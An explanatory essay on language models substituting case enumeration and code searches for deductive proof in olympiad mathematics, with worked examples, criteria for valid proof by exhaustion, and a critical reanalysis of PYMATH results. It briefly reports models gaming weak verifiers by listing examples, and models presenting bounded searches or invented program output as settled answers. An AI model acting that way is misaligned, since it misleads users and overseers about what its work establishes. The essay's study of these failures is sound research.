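# Why language models replace deductive proof with exhaustive enumeration in olympiad problems, and what this says about their reasoning

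## What the shift from proof to enumeration looks like

Olympiad problems are mathematics competition questions for secondary-school students. They draw on school algebra, geometry, combinatorics and number theory, but routine methods rarely work on them, and a solver usually needs an idea before any calculation helps. Language models, which researchers test on these problems, now answer many of them correctly. But they often stop deducing partway through the argument and start checking cases, in a way that a contest marker would not accept.

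A deductive proof is an argument in which each step follows from the assumptions or from earlier steps, so the conclusion holds for every case the problem covers. Enumeration means checking candidate cases one by one, in text or by running code. Whether the difference affects a solver's score depends on the marking. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each, allows no calculators, and gives full marks only for a complete and correct proof. Other contests mark only a short final answer. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs one of these, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, as a qualifier for its own proof olympiad. Each of the exam's 15 answers is an integer from 0 to 999, and a student who guesses the correct integer gets the same score as one who proves it.

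Tests for language models also differ in whether they grade final answers or proofs. For *MathArena*, a benchmark that draws on newly held contests, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used a program to extract and compare final answers and had two human judges read each proof. The researchers warn that a model can reach a correct final answer through pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration.

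Most models that do well on these problems are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long series of intermediate steps, or "chain of thought" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), before they answer. Many can also use a code interpreter to write and run programs, usually in Python, while they answer. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes text or code, a sandbox runs the code, and the model continues with the printed output or error message added to its text. Much of the models' skill comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, often a comparison of final answers, decides whether a response earns a reward. Because such a check needs an answer it can compare, Cheng and colleagues left proof questions out of their 4,325 training problems.

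### Six consecutive integers

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compares models with and without a code interpreter. Its appendix includes a short solution by Gemini-2.5-Flash, a 2025 Google reasoning model that newer ones have long since surpassed, in which the change of method is easy to see. The researchers chose the solution as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen. The problem, from the 2017 Junior Balkan Mathematical Olympiad, is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two, plus the product of two others, equals the product of the remaining two.

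The model began well. It called the smallest number n, so that the set runs from n to n+5, and counted 15 ways to split the six numbers into three pairs. Each split gives three equations, since any of the three products could stand alone on one side. That makes 45 equations. The model then put the largest possible product, (n+4)(n+5), on its own side and worked through the three ways to pair the other four numbers:

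- n(n+1) + (n+2)(n+3) = (n+4)(n+5) simplifies to n² − 3n − 14 = 0, which has no integer solution.
- n(n+2) + (n+1)(n+3) = (n+4)(n+5) simplifies to n² − 3n − 17 = 0, which has none either.
- n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2) = (n+4)(n+5) simplifies to n² − 3n − 18 = 0, whose only positive solution is n = 6.

All of this is correct, and the last equation yields the set from 6 to 11, since 6·9 + 7·8 = 10·11.

With 42 equations remaining, the model proposed a Python script to check all 15 partitions, "to ensure there are no other solutions". The script tried every partition for each n up to some limit and returned three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. A modified version printed the pairings, which for the two new sets are 1·2 + 3·6 = 4·5 and 2·5 + 3·6 = 4·7. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions", and on the next line it gave the three sets as the answer.

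The answer is right. The write-up lacks any reason why an n beyond the script's limit could not work, and since the integers never run out, a longer run of the same script would not have supplied one. The reason is short, and it appears in one of the solutions on Art of Problem Solving's *2017 JBMO Problems/Problem 1*, a page on a community site for competition mathematics. The two products on the same side use four of the six numbers. Their sum is smallest when those four are n, n+1, n+2 and n+3. Of the three ways to pair these, n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2) gives the least, 2n² + 6n + 2, while the others give 2n² + 6n + 3 and 2n² + 6n + 6. The product on the other side is at most (n+4)(n+5), which is n² + 9n + 20. So if the two sides are equal,

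2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20.

This rearranges to n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, or (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, and for positive n that means n ≤ 6.

A finite check can settle a claim about infinitely many integers only if there is such a cutoff, a proved bound beyond which no further solution can exist. Here the cutoff leaves six values of n with 45 equations each. A script can easily check these 270 small sums, and a person could do it in an hour or two. If the model had proved the inequality, the script it had already run would have completed a proof by exhaustion, a valid proof that splits a claim into finitely many cases, shows that no case is missing, and settles each one.

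The model had almost written the inequality. Its third equation contains the quadratic that gives the bound, n² − 3n − 18, and the only missing steps were to identify this pairing as the extreme one and replace "equals" with "at most". The model also abandoned another route to a proof. Each of the 45 equations simplifies to a quadratic in n, so each has at most two solutions. Solving the remaining 42 in the same way as the first three would have covered every n without a bound, and a script could have done that too. Instead, the model looped over values of n, of which there are infinitely many.

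Human solvers also check cases on this problem. Another solution on the Art of Problem Solving page first uses remainders to reduce the number of cases. Each pair must contain one odd and one even number, because otherwise exactly one of the three products would be odd. The two multiples of 3 must form a pair, because otherwise exactly two of the products would be divisible by 3. These rules leave two of the 15 partitions for any given n. The solver then gets n ≤ 6 from the inequalities and checks the remaining cases by hand. A marker would accept this solution, and would have accepted the model's script if it had included the bound.

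### Three forms of the shift

A model can check cases without a tool by listing possibilities in its chain of thought and working out each in words, as Gemini-2.5-Flash did with its first three equations. The obvious danger is that a slip in one case goes unnoticed and later steps build on it. In an extreme example, Cheng and colleagues trained a small open model only on solutions that used code, then took the interpreter away and asked for the smallest positive integer that is not a sum of 7,263 powers of 2, each with a plus or minus sign. The model turned to small cases, wrote out a Python program for sums of four powers, made up the program's output, and concluded from it that 31 cannot be written as such a sum. In fact 31 = 16 + 8 + 8 − 1, and the smallest number that cannot be written this way is 171. From this and another invented output for five powers, the model inferred a false general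 formula, and it ended in a repetitive loop that used up its token limit. This was an experimental model, and the researchers largely fixed the problem by mixing text-only solutions into the training data.

In a scripted search, the model writes a program that runs through candidates and prints those that fit. This mostly eliminates arithmetic slips, but the result depends on the range searched. To count necklaces of 16 red and blue beads under a restriction on runs of one colour, Cheng and colleagues' finished model looped over all 65,536 possible colourings. In another of their examples, the search did not cover every case. The task was to add up all good k up to 1,997, where an integer k is good if there are positive integers a < b with a³ = (ka+1)b + k. The model's script tried every a up to 2,000 and printed 16 values of k: the numbers from 2 to 12, then 27, 30, 64, 112 and 418.

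That printout is far from a complete list. Setting a = k³ and b = k⁵ − k solves the equation for every k from 2 upwards, so all the integers from 2 to 1,997 are good. The unbroken run stops at 12 only because 12³ (1,728) is within the limit on a and 13³ (2,197) is not. The model then used algebra to generalise from the printout. Cheng and colleagues classify this use of code, as a source of conjectures, as "empirical discovery".

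Sometimes the search is hardly visible in the finished solution. The appendix of Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also includes a problem about a "lame king", a chess piece that moves like a king but never to another cell in its own column. The king starts in the top-left corner of a 7×7 board, and the problem is to find the largest number of cells it can visit without repeating one. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the correct answer, 43. Its solution mentioned a sharper counting argument to show that no path does better, but did not carry it out. To show that a path of that length exists, it referred to a backtracking computer search or an easy drawing, and printed a path with gaps in it. The upper bound has a short proof. Every move changes the column by one, a fact already in o4-mini's solution, so the king alternates between odd-numbered and even-numbered columns. The even-numbered columns hold only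 21 cells, so a path that starts in column 1 can include at most 22 cells from the odd-numbered columns, and 43 in all.

Models use numerical sweeps in problems about real numbers, where no list of candidates could be complete. The program evaluates a quantity at many sampled points, usually in rounded arithmetic, and the model takes the lowest or highest value as the minimum or maximum, even though the points between samples are untested. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues open their paper with a case in which a model without tools derived a minimum step by step, while the same model with the interpreter searched for it through repeated numerical checks. Both approaches gave the right value. The researchers also collected phrases that tend to come just before a model substitutes computation for argument. They found 17 distinct wordings for numerical checking and four for systematic search, though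 the number of wordings is a poor measure of how common each habit is.

Numerical optimisation is similar to the sweep. One problem in Cheng and colleagues places 60 real numbers in a circle so that they total 0 and neighbours differ by at most 1, and asks for the largest possible sum S of every twelfth number. The model used a linear-programming solver, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints, and got 15.0, the true maximum. A solver of this type is far more trustworthy than a test of sample points, but its output doesn't show a reader why the maximum is 15, and there is a simple proof. A number d places away from a chosen number p is at least p − d, so the block of twelve numbers around p adds up to at least 12p − 36. Five such blocks make up the circle, so 0 ≥ 12S − 180, and hence S ≤ 15.

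### Four views and two questions

Researchers explain the shift in different ways. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues argue that access to code displaces reasoning, and they say a model has tool-induced myopia when it narrows its reasoning to what its tool can compute. Another explanation is training, because RLVR rewards only outputs that pass the check. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that models trained this way, when asked for a general logical rule, sometimes just listed the labelled examples, which a weak checker accepted. On a more favourable reading, enumeration is a sensible use of computation. Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a code interpreter lets a model reach solutions it could not feasibly write out in text. The least favourable explanation is that a model enumerates because it lacks the insight a proof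 needs.

The choice between these views depends on two questions. The first is whether models present unproved enumeration as conclusive. A model that states how far it searched and that it has no proof has used a computer much as a mathematician would, which fits the favourable reading well. It is harder to defend a model that writes "therefore" straight after a bounded search. The second question is whether models still enumerate when users ask for a proof and developers train them to write one. If they then enumerate much less, tools and rewards probably account for most of the habit. If they continue as before, a lack of insight becomes the likelier explanation.

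## When checking cases is a proof and when it is not

The four explanations differ over why models enumerate, but not over when enumeration proves something. A single case can prove that something exists or refute a claim that something never happens, however the solver found it. For example, a script that printed only the set from 6 to 11 would have proved that the six-integers problem has a solution, because a reader can check that 6·9 + 7·8 = 10·11. But showing that a list of solutions is complete means making a claim about every n, so the solver needs an argument that links the tested values of n to all the others.

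Write D for the domain, meaning all the cases that a claim covers, and S for the finite set of cases that someone checks. Checking S proves the claim for all of D if four conditions hold:

1. There is a proof that S covers D, so that a claim true throughout S must be true throughout D. A cutoff provides this, and so can a symmetry, a periodic pattern or an induction.
2. The procedure that generates the cases omits no member of S.
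3. The test for each case is exact, so that rounding cannot turn a failure into a success.
4. There is a record, such as a program, a full list of cases or a formal proof, that other people can check.

A solver who keeps no record may still be right, but gives nobody else a reason to believe it.

### Covering the whole domain

A long run of successful cases is, on its own, weak evidence for a general claim. The expression n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 40·41 + 41 = 41², which is not prime.

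Some patterns hold for far longer before they fail. In 1919 George Pólya studied the claim that, for every N from 2 upwards, at least half of the positive whole numbers up to N have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats, so that 12 = 2·2·3 has three). Brian Haselgrove proved the claim false in 1958, and the smallest N at which it fails is 906,150,257. A script that tested a million values of N per second would take fifteen minutes to reach it. The Mertens conjecture, a related claim about prime factors, had held for every value anyone had computed when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. Their proof did not identify a number at which it fails.

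To be a proof, a finite check needs a reason why the untested cases cannot behave differently. Sometimes that reason is periodicity. To prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n, it is enough to test n = 0 to 5, where the values are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, because the remainder of n³ − n on division by 6 depends only on the remainder of n on division by 6.

In other proofs, a general estimate covers the large cases and a computer checks the small ones. *A Proof of Fraenkel's Conjecture* (2026) concerns ways of dividing the whole numbers among several sequences, each made by rounding down the multiples of a fixed number after a shift. Part of the proof must rule out certain systems for every value of a whole-number parameter Q. Exact computation handles Q from 4 to 715, and it can stop there because estimates cover all larger values. Small cases also helped the authors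 find the proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had resolved the cases of 8 to 11 sequences, and the authors credit that work with inspiring key ideas of their general strategy.

Induction can extend a finite check to infinitely many cases without a cutoff. *Certified Return-Word Induction for a Perturbed Hofstadter Recursion* (2026) studies a sequence in which earlier terms determine how far back to look for the terms used to compute the next one. If the rule ever called for a term before the first, the sequence would end, and computing a billion terms could not rule this out for the next step. The proof describes the sequence's growth using a finite system that includes 92 states and 122 transition rules. A program checked every state and rule, and an induction shows that the sequence never leaves the system.

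*Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a program for problems whose main difficulty is coverage. The program receives two equations about an operation ⋄, a rule that combines any two elements of a set into one. It has to decide whether the target equation holds in every set where the given equation does. Suppose the given equation is x ⋄ x = x and the target is x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. On the set {0, 1}, let a ⋄ b always equal a. Then x ⋄ x = x holds, but 0 ⋄ 1 is 0 while 1 ⋄ 0 is 1. This one counterexample, or "countermodel", is enough to show that the target does not follow.

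Rózsa therefore starts with small sets, on which it can try every operation. There are 16 operations on two elements and 19,683 on three, but more than four billion on four, so for larger sets it has to be selective. Symmetry reduces some of the work. When Rózsa looks for a six-element countermodel to a target with four variables, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 ways to assign elements to the variables. But renaming the elements of a countermodel gives another countermodel, so Rózsa only has to consider which variables are assigned the same element, which leaves 15 cases.

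Kissas writes that a search of small sets that finds no countermodel "excludes countermodels only at those sizes". In a rerun of a 200-problem competition set, Rózsa refuted 100 implications. For 21 of them, its countermodel had seven, eight or eleven elements, sizes it tries only after finding no countermodel with two or three elements. A solver that took that earlier failure as a proof would have been wrong on all 21.

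Even checking every finite set can fail to prove a statement, because the statement may fail only on an infinite set. For example, any one-to-one map from a finite set to itself reaches every element, but on the whole numbers from 0 upwards the map n → n + 1 is one-to-one and never reaches 0. Kissas collected 821 false implications to test this boundary, and 819 of them hold on every finite set and fail only on an infinite one. For such problems Rózsa uses one fixed infinite set, on which it refuted 147 of the 821. It tests a handful of elements to show that the target fails there, but it has to derive the given equation from a law proved for the whole set, since finitely many tests cannot show that the equation always holds "without a proved cutoff or an argument covering every index".

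### Lists with gaps

A search can cover the right range and still miss cases if the code that generates them is wrong. Call a whole number powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 72 = 2³·3². Suppose a solver wants all pairs of consecutive powerful numbers and writes a script that runs through the perfect powers (squares, cubes and higher powers). The script will find 8 and 9 but no other pair, however far it runs, because 8 and 9 are the only consecutive positive whole numbers that are both perfect powers, as Preda Mihăilescu proved in 2002. But infinitely many other pairs of consecutive powerful numbers exist, such as 288 = 2⁵·3² and 289 = 17². The script misses them because it never generates numbers like 288, which are powerful but not perfect powers.

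Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, used a proof to rule out this kind of error. The conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. They verified it up to 10¹⁴ in the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a formally written proof. If a triple began with an even number, one of its members would be divisible by 2 but not by 4, and so would not be powerful. A triple of powerful numbers must therefore begin and end with odd powerful numbers that are two apart.

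The paper then proves that every odd powerful number has the form a²b³, where a and b are odd and no prime divides b more than once, and that its generator produces every such number in a given interval. It divides the range into 3,204 intervals and overlaps neighbouring searches so that no pair is missed at a boundary. The search took about 30 hours of processor time and found seven pairs, the smallest of which is 25 and 27. In each pair, the number in between has a prime factor that divides it only once, as 2 divides 26.

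This search has a complete list, an exact test and a public record, but it doesn't prove the conjecture because it has no cutoff, meaning a size beyond which no counterexample can exist. The claim covers only the range checked. The abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of a, b and c when a + b = c, would imply that at most finitely many triples exist, but that wouldn't give a cutoff without a limit on their size.

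Few solvers will prove in Lean that a generator is correct. In *BootLoops*, Schwartz (2026) presents a toolkit of exact-computation programs for language models to operate, and asks that any list claimed to be complete come with a proof that it missed nothing. For this proof, Schwartz wants "an identity that the full list satisfies and a partial list cannot". For example, a formula of Carl Ludwig Siegel's gives the total weight of all the lattices (regular grids of points) in certain families before any are listed. A list of these lattices is complete exactly when its weights add up to that total.

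A smaller example works the same way. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to draw lines between four labelled points, since each of the six possible lines is either present or absent. If the labels are ignored, only 11 different shapes remain. A solver can check a list of these shapes by counting the labelled drawings of each: 1 for the drawing with no lines, 6 for a single line, 12 for a path through all four points, and so on. If the counts add up to 64, no shape is missing, whereas a list that left out the path would give a total of 52.

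A bug may also make a program skip cases even when the argument behind it is sound, and Schwartz considers this a particular danger when an AI model does the proving. The precaution is to plant solutions in the search space and check that the program finds them. The search for good values of k in Cheng and colleagues would have failed this test with k = 13, because the solution lay beyond the script's limit. The test checks only the code, not the argument, and a program that finds a planted solution may still miss others.

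### Rounded values and sampled points

On a calculator that shows ten digits, 3987¹² + 4365¹² and 4472¹² both appear as 6.397665635 × 10⁴³. They are different numbers, because 3 divides both 3987 and 4365, and therefore the sum, but doesn't divide 4472. If they were equal, they would contradict Fermat's Last Theorem. Python's whole-number arithmetic is exact and would show the difference. Its standard test for approximate equality, *math.isclose*, allows an error of one part in a billion by default, so it would return True for these two numbers.

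More digits are not always a cure. Schwartz uses an example known as Muller's recurrence, which starts from x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −4 and continues with

xₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/xₙ + 3000/(xₙxₙ₋₁).

The true value of x₁₀₀ is about 6.000000016. A computer that works with 16 digits gives 100, and so does one that works with 50. Any rounding error brings in a second solution of the recurrence, which tends to 100 and grows about seventeenfold at each step relative to the true one. A solver who raised the precision from 16 to 50 digits and got the same answer might reasonably think it confirmed. Algebra gives the right limit at once, since

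xₙ = (3·6ⁿ⁺¹ − 4·5ⁿ⁺¹)/(3·6ⁿ − 4·5ⁿ)

satisfies the recurrence and both starting values, and the powers of 6 dominate as n grows.

One remedy is ball arithmetic, which stores each number as a midpoint and a radius and rounds the radius up at every step so that the true value stays inside the ball. With 16 or 50 digits of precision, the radius for x₁₀₀ becomes infinite, which shows that no digit is reliable. Schwartz's program then raises the precision to 240 digits and returns a value near 6 with at least 16 guaranteed digits.

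A numerical sweep can also miss a counterexample that lies between the sampled points, even if every computed value is exact. For example, the claim that (3x − 1)² > 0 for every x from 0 to 1 fails at x = 1/3, but checking every multiple of 0.01, 0.001 or any finer decimal step would not reveal this, because 1/3 has no finite decimal expansion.

A sweep can prove an inequality over a whole interval if the solver also has a bound on how fast the function changes. Samples alone are not enough, however many there are, because the function could dip between them. Suppose the slope of f never exceeds L in size and the samples are a distance h apart. Every point is then within h/2 of a sample, so f can fall below the lowest sampled value by at most Lh/2. Consider f(x) = x³ − x + 1/2 between 0 and 1. Its slope, 3x² − 1, lies between −1 and 2, so we can take L = 2. With eleven samples at 0, 0.1,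 0.2, ..., 1, the lowest value is 0.116, at x = 0.6. Since Lh/2 is 0.1, f is at least 0.016 between 0 and 1, which proves that it is positive there.

Programs can automate this kind of argument. The Lean library LeanCert has commands that prove statements such as x² + sin x ≤ 2 for every x from 0 to 1 by calculating with intervals instead of single points. Olympiad inequalities are harder to prove this way because most of them become equalities somewhere. In a² + b² ≥ 2ab, for example, the two sides are equal whenever a = b. Around such a point the balls for the two sides overlap, and Schwartz notes that overlapping balls are consistent with both equal and slightly different values. Finer sampling shrinks this doubtful region but never removes it. The algebraic proof works even where a = b, because a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)² and a square is never negative.

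### Records and Lean's case splits

Readers have to take an exhaustive search on trust if they cannot inspect it. Donovan Johnson's 2011 search for consecutive powerful numbers went up to 10²², a hundred million times further than the search in Lean, but according to Mian and Siddique, its method is undocumented and its program is unpublished. By contrast, *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* (2026), a paper on Conway's Game of Life, relies on finite computations that anyone can repeat with a single command, and it verifies key statements by two separate methods.

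The same standard appears in instructions for AI systems. Under the grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), a grader must reject a solution that generalises from a pattern without proving the properties it relies on, or that omits long algebraic calculations, even if it outlines how to do them. In *EPOCH*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) built an AI research agent that records what kind of support each mathematical result has and separates finite computations from general arguments and formal proofs. It also records a "missing bridge" where the step from one to another is absent. The researchers write that passing a finite test "supports only its declared coverage". A check can end as passed, failed or unresolved, and the agent keeps only results that pass.

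Lean enforces the conditions automatically. Its users build proofs with commands called tactics, and the tactic for finite case splits is *interval_cases*. According to the Lean community's *Induction / case distinction* manual, the tactic searches for a lower and an upper bound on a variable, and splits the proof into one case per value only if it finds both. Given n ≥ 3 and n < 5, it produces the cases n = 3 and n = 4. For natural numbers, it supplies the lower bound 0, according to the documentation of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. An upper bound has to come from the problem or from a step the user has already proved, so the user cannot stop at an arbitrary large number, as the author of a script can.

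Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, give an example from a 2000 contest. If natural numbers a, m and c add up to 12, then amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112. The Lean proof first shows that each variable is at most 12. It then applies *interval_cases* to all three, which gives 13³ = 2,197 combinations. Only 91 add up to 12. Lean rules out the others by contradiction and verifies the inequality in the 91 that remain.

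A human proof of the same inequality needs no cases. Since a + m + c = 12, the expression equals (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13. The three factors add up to 15, and a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the maximum is 5³ − 13 = 112. This argument also covers fractions and, with little change, gives an upper bound for any other total, while the case split would have to be redone. Both are equally good proofs of the stated claim. Wang and colleagues even encourage enumeration when a problem limits its variables to a small range, instructing the model in their prompt to ignore the original informal proof and go through the cases.

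### The lame king

The lame king problem, in which the king may never move within its own column, shows what a search and an argument can each establish on the same question. o4-mini fully worked out only one bound, that a king who visits all 49 cells needs at least 7 moves, which is true but unhelpful. It then asserted that 42 moves is the best possible, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read this as an implicit appeal to computer enumeration.

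A proof that 43 is the maximum needs an upper bound and a path that reaches it. Parity gives the upper bound, because the king alternates between odd and even columns and the even columns have only 21 cells. To reach 43, the king can zigzag down columns 1 and 2, up columns 3 and 4, and down columns 5 and 6, then step into column 7. The numbers below give the order of its visits.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 | Column 7 |
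|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 25 | 26 | 31 | 32 | – |
| 5 | 6 | 23 | 24 | 33 | 34 | – |
| 7 | 8 | 21 | 22 | 35 | 36 | – |
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 20 | 37 | 38 | – |
| 11 | 12 | 17 | 18 | 39 | 40 | – |
| 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 41 | 42 | 43 |

A backtracking search, which extends a path cell by cell and retreats when it gets stuck, could have found this path or another of the same length. The printed path would prove that 43 is possible, whatever the quality of the code. A search that stopped there would leave open whether 44 is possible. To exclude 44, the program would have to rule out every path of that length. The board is finite, so the search needs no cutoff, and a complete search with correct code and a checkable record would prove the upper bound as firmly as the parity argument does.

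The parity argument is much shorter, and it applies to other boards. With m rows and 2k + 1 columns, the even columns have mk cells, so a path from the corner visits at most 2mk + 1 cells, and the same zigzag reaches that number. With an even number of columns, the zigzag visits every cell. A search settles only one board at a time. For square boards with sides from 1 to 8, it would return 1, 4, 7, 16, 21, 36, 43 and 64. A solver who guessed the rule from this list would be right, but would have no more of a proof than someone who had checked that n² + n + 41 is prime for n up to 39. Either method would have been enough for the 7×7 board alone, but o4-mini's solution completes neither.

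## The view that access to code displaces reasoning

o4-mini had a code interpreter available when it left the lame king problem half proved. Without one, it might have finished the parity argument, or it might have written something just as incomplete. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues argue that the interpreter often makes the difference. They posted their paper in November 2025 and presented it in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

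The narrowing of reasoning that the researchers call tool-induced myopia can take several forms. A model may list cases instead of proving a claim, skip derivations, treat a check of examples as proof for all cases, or stop as soon as the code returns something plausible. The researchers are interested in solutions where running a program was sensible, the program worked and the final answer is correct, but the output has replaced the derivation. A model that uses code only for an exact calculation, such as a determinant, and gives the necessary derivation does not count as myopic.

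One of their examples comes from Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The problem calls a set of m points (m ≥ 2) overdetermined if some nonzero polynomial of degree at most m − 2 passes through all of them. It asks how many overdetermined subsets a set of n points can have if the whole set is not overdetermined. The model wrote a search program, debugged it several times, and found 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n subsets for n = 2, 3 and 4. It then began running more checks on the pattern.

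The formula is right, but the search does not prove it, and one of its examples was faulty. The model counted (0, 0) and (2, 0) as an overdetermined pair, but the only constant polynomial through both points is zero, which the problem excludes. A proof requires a construction for every n and an upper bound. The construction has n − 1 points at height 1 and one at another height, all with different x-coordinates. Any two or more of the points at height 1 lie on the constant polynomial 1, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n overdetermined subsets.

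For the upper bound, suppose a set of k + 1 points has two different overdetermined subsets of k points. Their polynomials have degree at most k − 2 and agree at the k − 1 points the subsets share, so they are the same polynomial, and the whole set is overdetermined. A set that is not overdetermined can therefore have at most one overdetermined subset with one point fewer. Counting down from n points, one size at a time, then gives a maximum of 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n. The example shows that the argument was missing, but not that the interpreter was the reason, because Claude Opus 4 might not have found the argument without the interpreter either.

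### PYMATH

To compare the same models with and without code, the researchers built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python helps but is not enough. They started with 3,472 problems from four existing collections and had GPT-5 judge whether Python would help with each one and whether it would be enough on its own. Two researchers then labelled 40 problems by hand. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems it had labelled "helpful but not sufficient", so a substantial minority of PYMATH may not fit that description.

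They used 1,000 of the problems for testing. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on these both without tools and with their company's own interpreter. When the interpreter was available, the model decided whether to use it. The researchers compared the solutions on four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of problems with a correct final answer.
- Win rate is the share of comparisons in which an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' work), here GPT-5, prefers one version of a solution to the other. The judge scores both for errors of logic, unproved assumptions, unsuitable strategies and mistakes in algebra or arithmetic, and picks the one with the lower average.
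- Miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that GPT-5 cannot find in the model's solution.
- Step correctness comes from a smaller model, which developers trained on about 800,000 annotated steps of mathematical reasoning to spot wrong ones.

The accuracy figures cover all 1,000 problems. The other three measures cover only the problems a model answered correctly, because the researchers wanted to know how a model reasons when it succeeds. Each arrow in the table points from the percentage without code access to the percentage with it.

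| Model | Accuracy | Win rate of the version with code | Miss rate | Step correctness | Problems on which the model ran code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 45.6 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 25.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 | 73.7 |
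| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 47.3 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 14.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 45.4 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 | 99.8 |
| Mean | 37.8 → 43.3 | 47.6 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 | 47.3 |

(The paper prints 37.6 and 45.9 for the mean accuracy and miss rate without code, but its seven rows average 37.8 and 46.2.)

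On average, access to code led to more correct answers but somewhat weaker arguments. Mean accuracy rose by 5.5 points, mostly because of o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The judge preferred the version without code in 52.4% of comparisons and the version with code in 47.6%. With code, the share of reference steps missing from solutions rose by 2.6 points, and step correctness fell by 5.6 points.

The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic figure, that models without tools "win up to 41.5% more often". This figure is a ratio for one model, GPT-4.1-mini. The judge preferred the version without code in 58.6% of comparisons and the version with code in 41.4%. The ratio of these shares is 1.415, and the difference is 17.2 percentage points. Megagon Labs, the researchers' employer, loosely restates the ratio on its web page *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs* as outperforming "by up to 41.5%", which readers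 could easily mistake for a gap in percentage points.

The researchers also grouped solutions by how often the model had called the interpreter: up to 3 times, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. For most models, the judge preferred the version without code more often as the number of calls rose. Miss rates generally rose too, and step correctness usually fell. The trend sometimes reversed in the last group, which the researchers attribute to its small size.

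The complexity of the code had no clear relationship to the miss rate. For each model, the researchers correlated the miss rate with the average number of lines in a block of code and with the number of independent paths through the program. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.26, and the researchers report none as statistically significant. This is consistent with their view, since a simple loop can replace a proof as easily as a long program can. In the six-integers problem, for example, a loop over n replaced an inequality.

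Finally, they looked at the kinds of error in solutions to problems that a model had answered correctly both with and without code. With code available, errors of logic became more common for all seven models, by 0.1 to 6.1 points, and unproved assumptions became more common for six. Algebraic and arithmetic errors fell for four models, by 10.3 points for Claude Opus 4 and by much less for the others, and rose slightly for the remaining three, although the researchers describe a consistent shift away from such errors. The increase in logical errors is therefore better supported than the decrease in algebraic and arithmetic ones.

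### Do the figures show displacement?

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues accept that none of their measures is enough alone. They argue that myopia shows up when accuracy stays level or rises while win rate falls, miss rate rises and step correctness drops. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash show this full pattern, and so does GPT-4.1-mini if a 1.3-point fall in accuracy counts as level. Gemini-2.0-Flash does not, because its step correctness rose.

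o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 don't fit either, because the judge did not prefer their solutions without code. For o4-mini the result was close to a tie. For Claude Opus 4, the judge preferred the version with code by 58.6% to 41.3%, which is hard to put down to chance. If both versions had to be correct, there were at most 280 comparisons, and 280 coin tosses would usually land within six points of an even split. This is awkward for the view, since Claude Opus 4 ran code on almost every problem.

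The judge's scoring offers a partial explanation. It gives arithmetic slips the same weight as unjustified leaps, so a solution can win by calculating accurately even if it proves less. With code, Claude Opus 4 made more logical errors and unproved assumptions, but far fewer strategic and arithmetic errors. This explanation does not work for o4-mini, which made more errors of all four kinds with code.

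GPT-4.1-mini, the source of the 41.5% figure, ran code on only 16.4% of problems, so most of its solutions in the "with code" condition contain no code. If the judge had split the comparisons for those solutions evenly, the version with code would have won 41.8% of all comparisons even if it had lost every one in which the model ran a program. It actually won 41.4%. Unless GPT-4.1-mini used code much more often on the problems it got right, something other than program output must have weakened its solutions. Access to a tool may change how a model writes even when it runs no code, but in that case program output is not replacing a derivation.

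GPT-5's results are the strongest evidence for the view. It ran code on nearly three quarters of the problems and its accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but all three measures of its reasoning got worse, including miss rate, which rose more than for any other model. GPT-5 was also the judge. Because both solutions it compared were by GPT-5, a preference for its own style would not obviously favour either, but a preference for continuous prose over code output might favour the one written without code.

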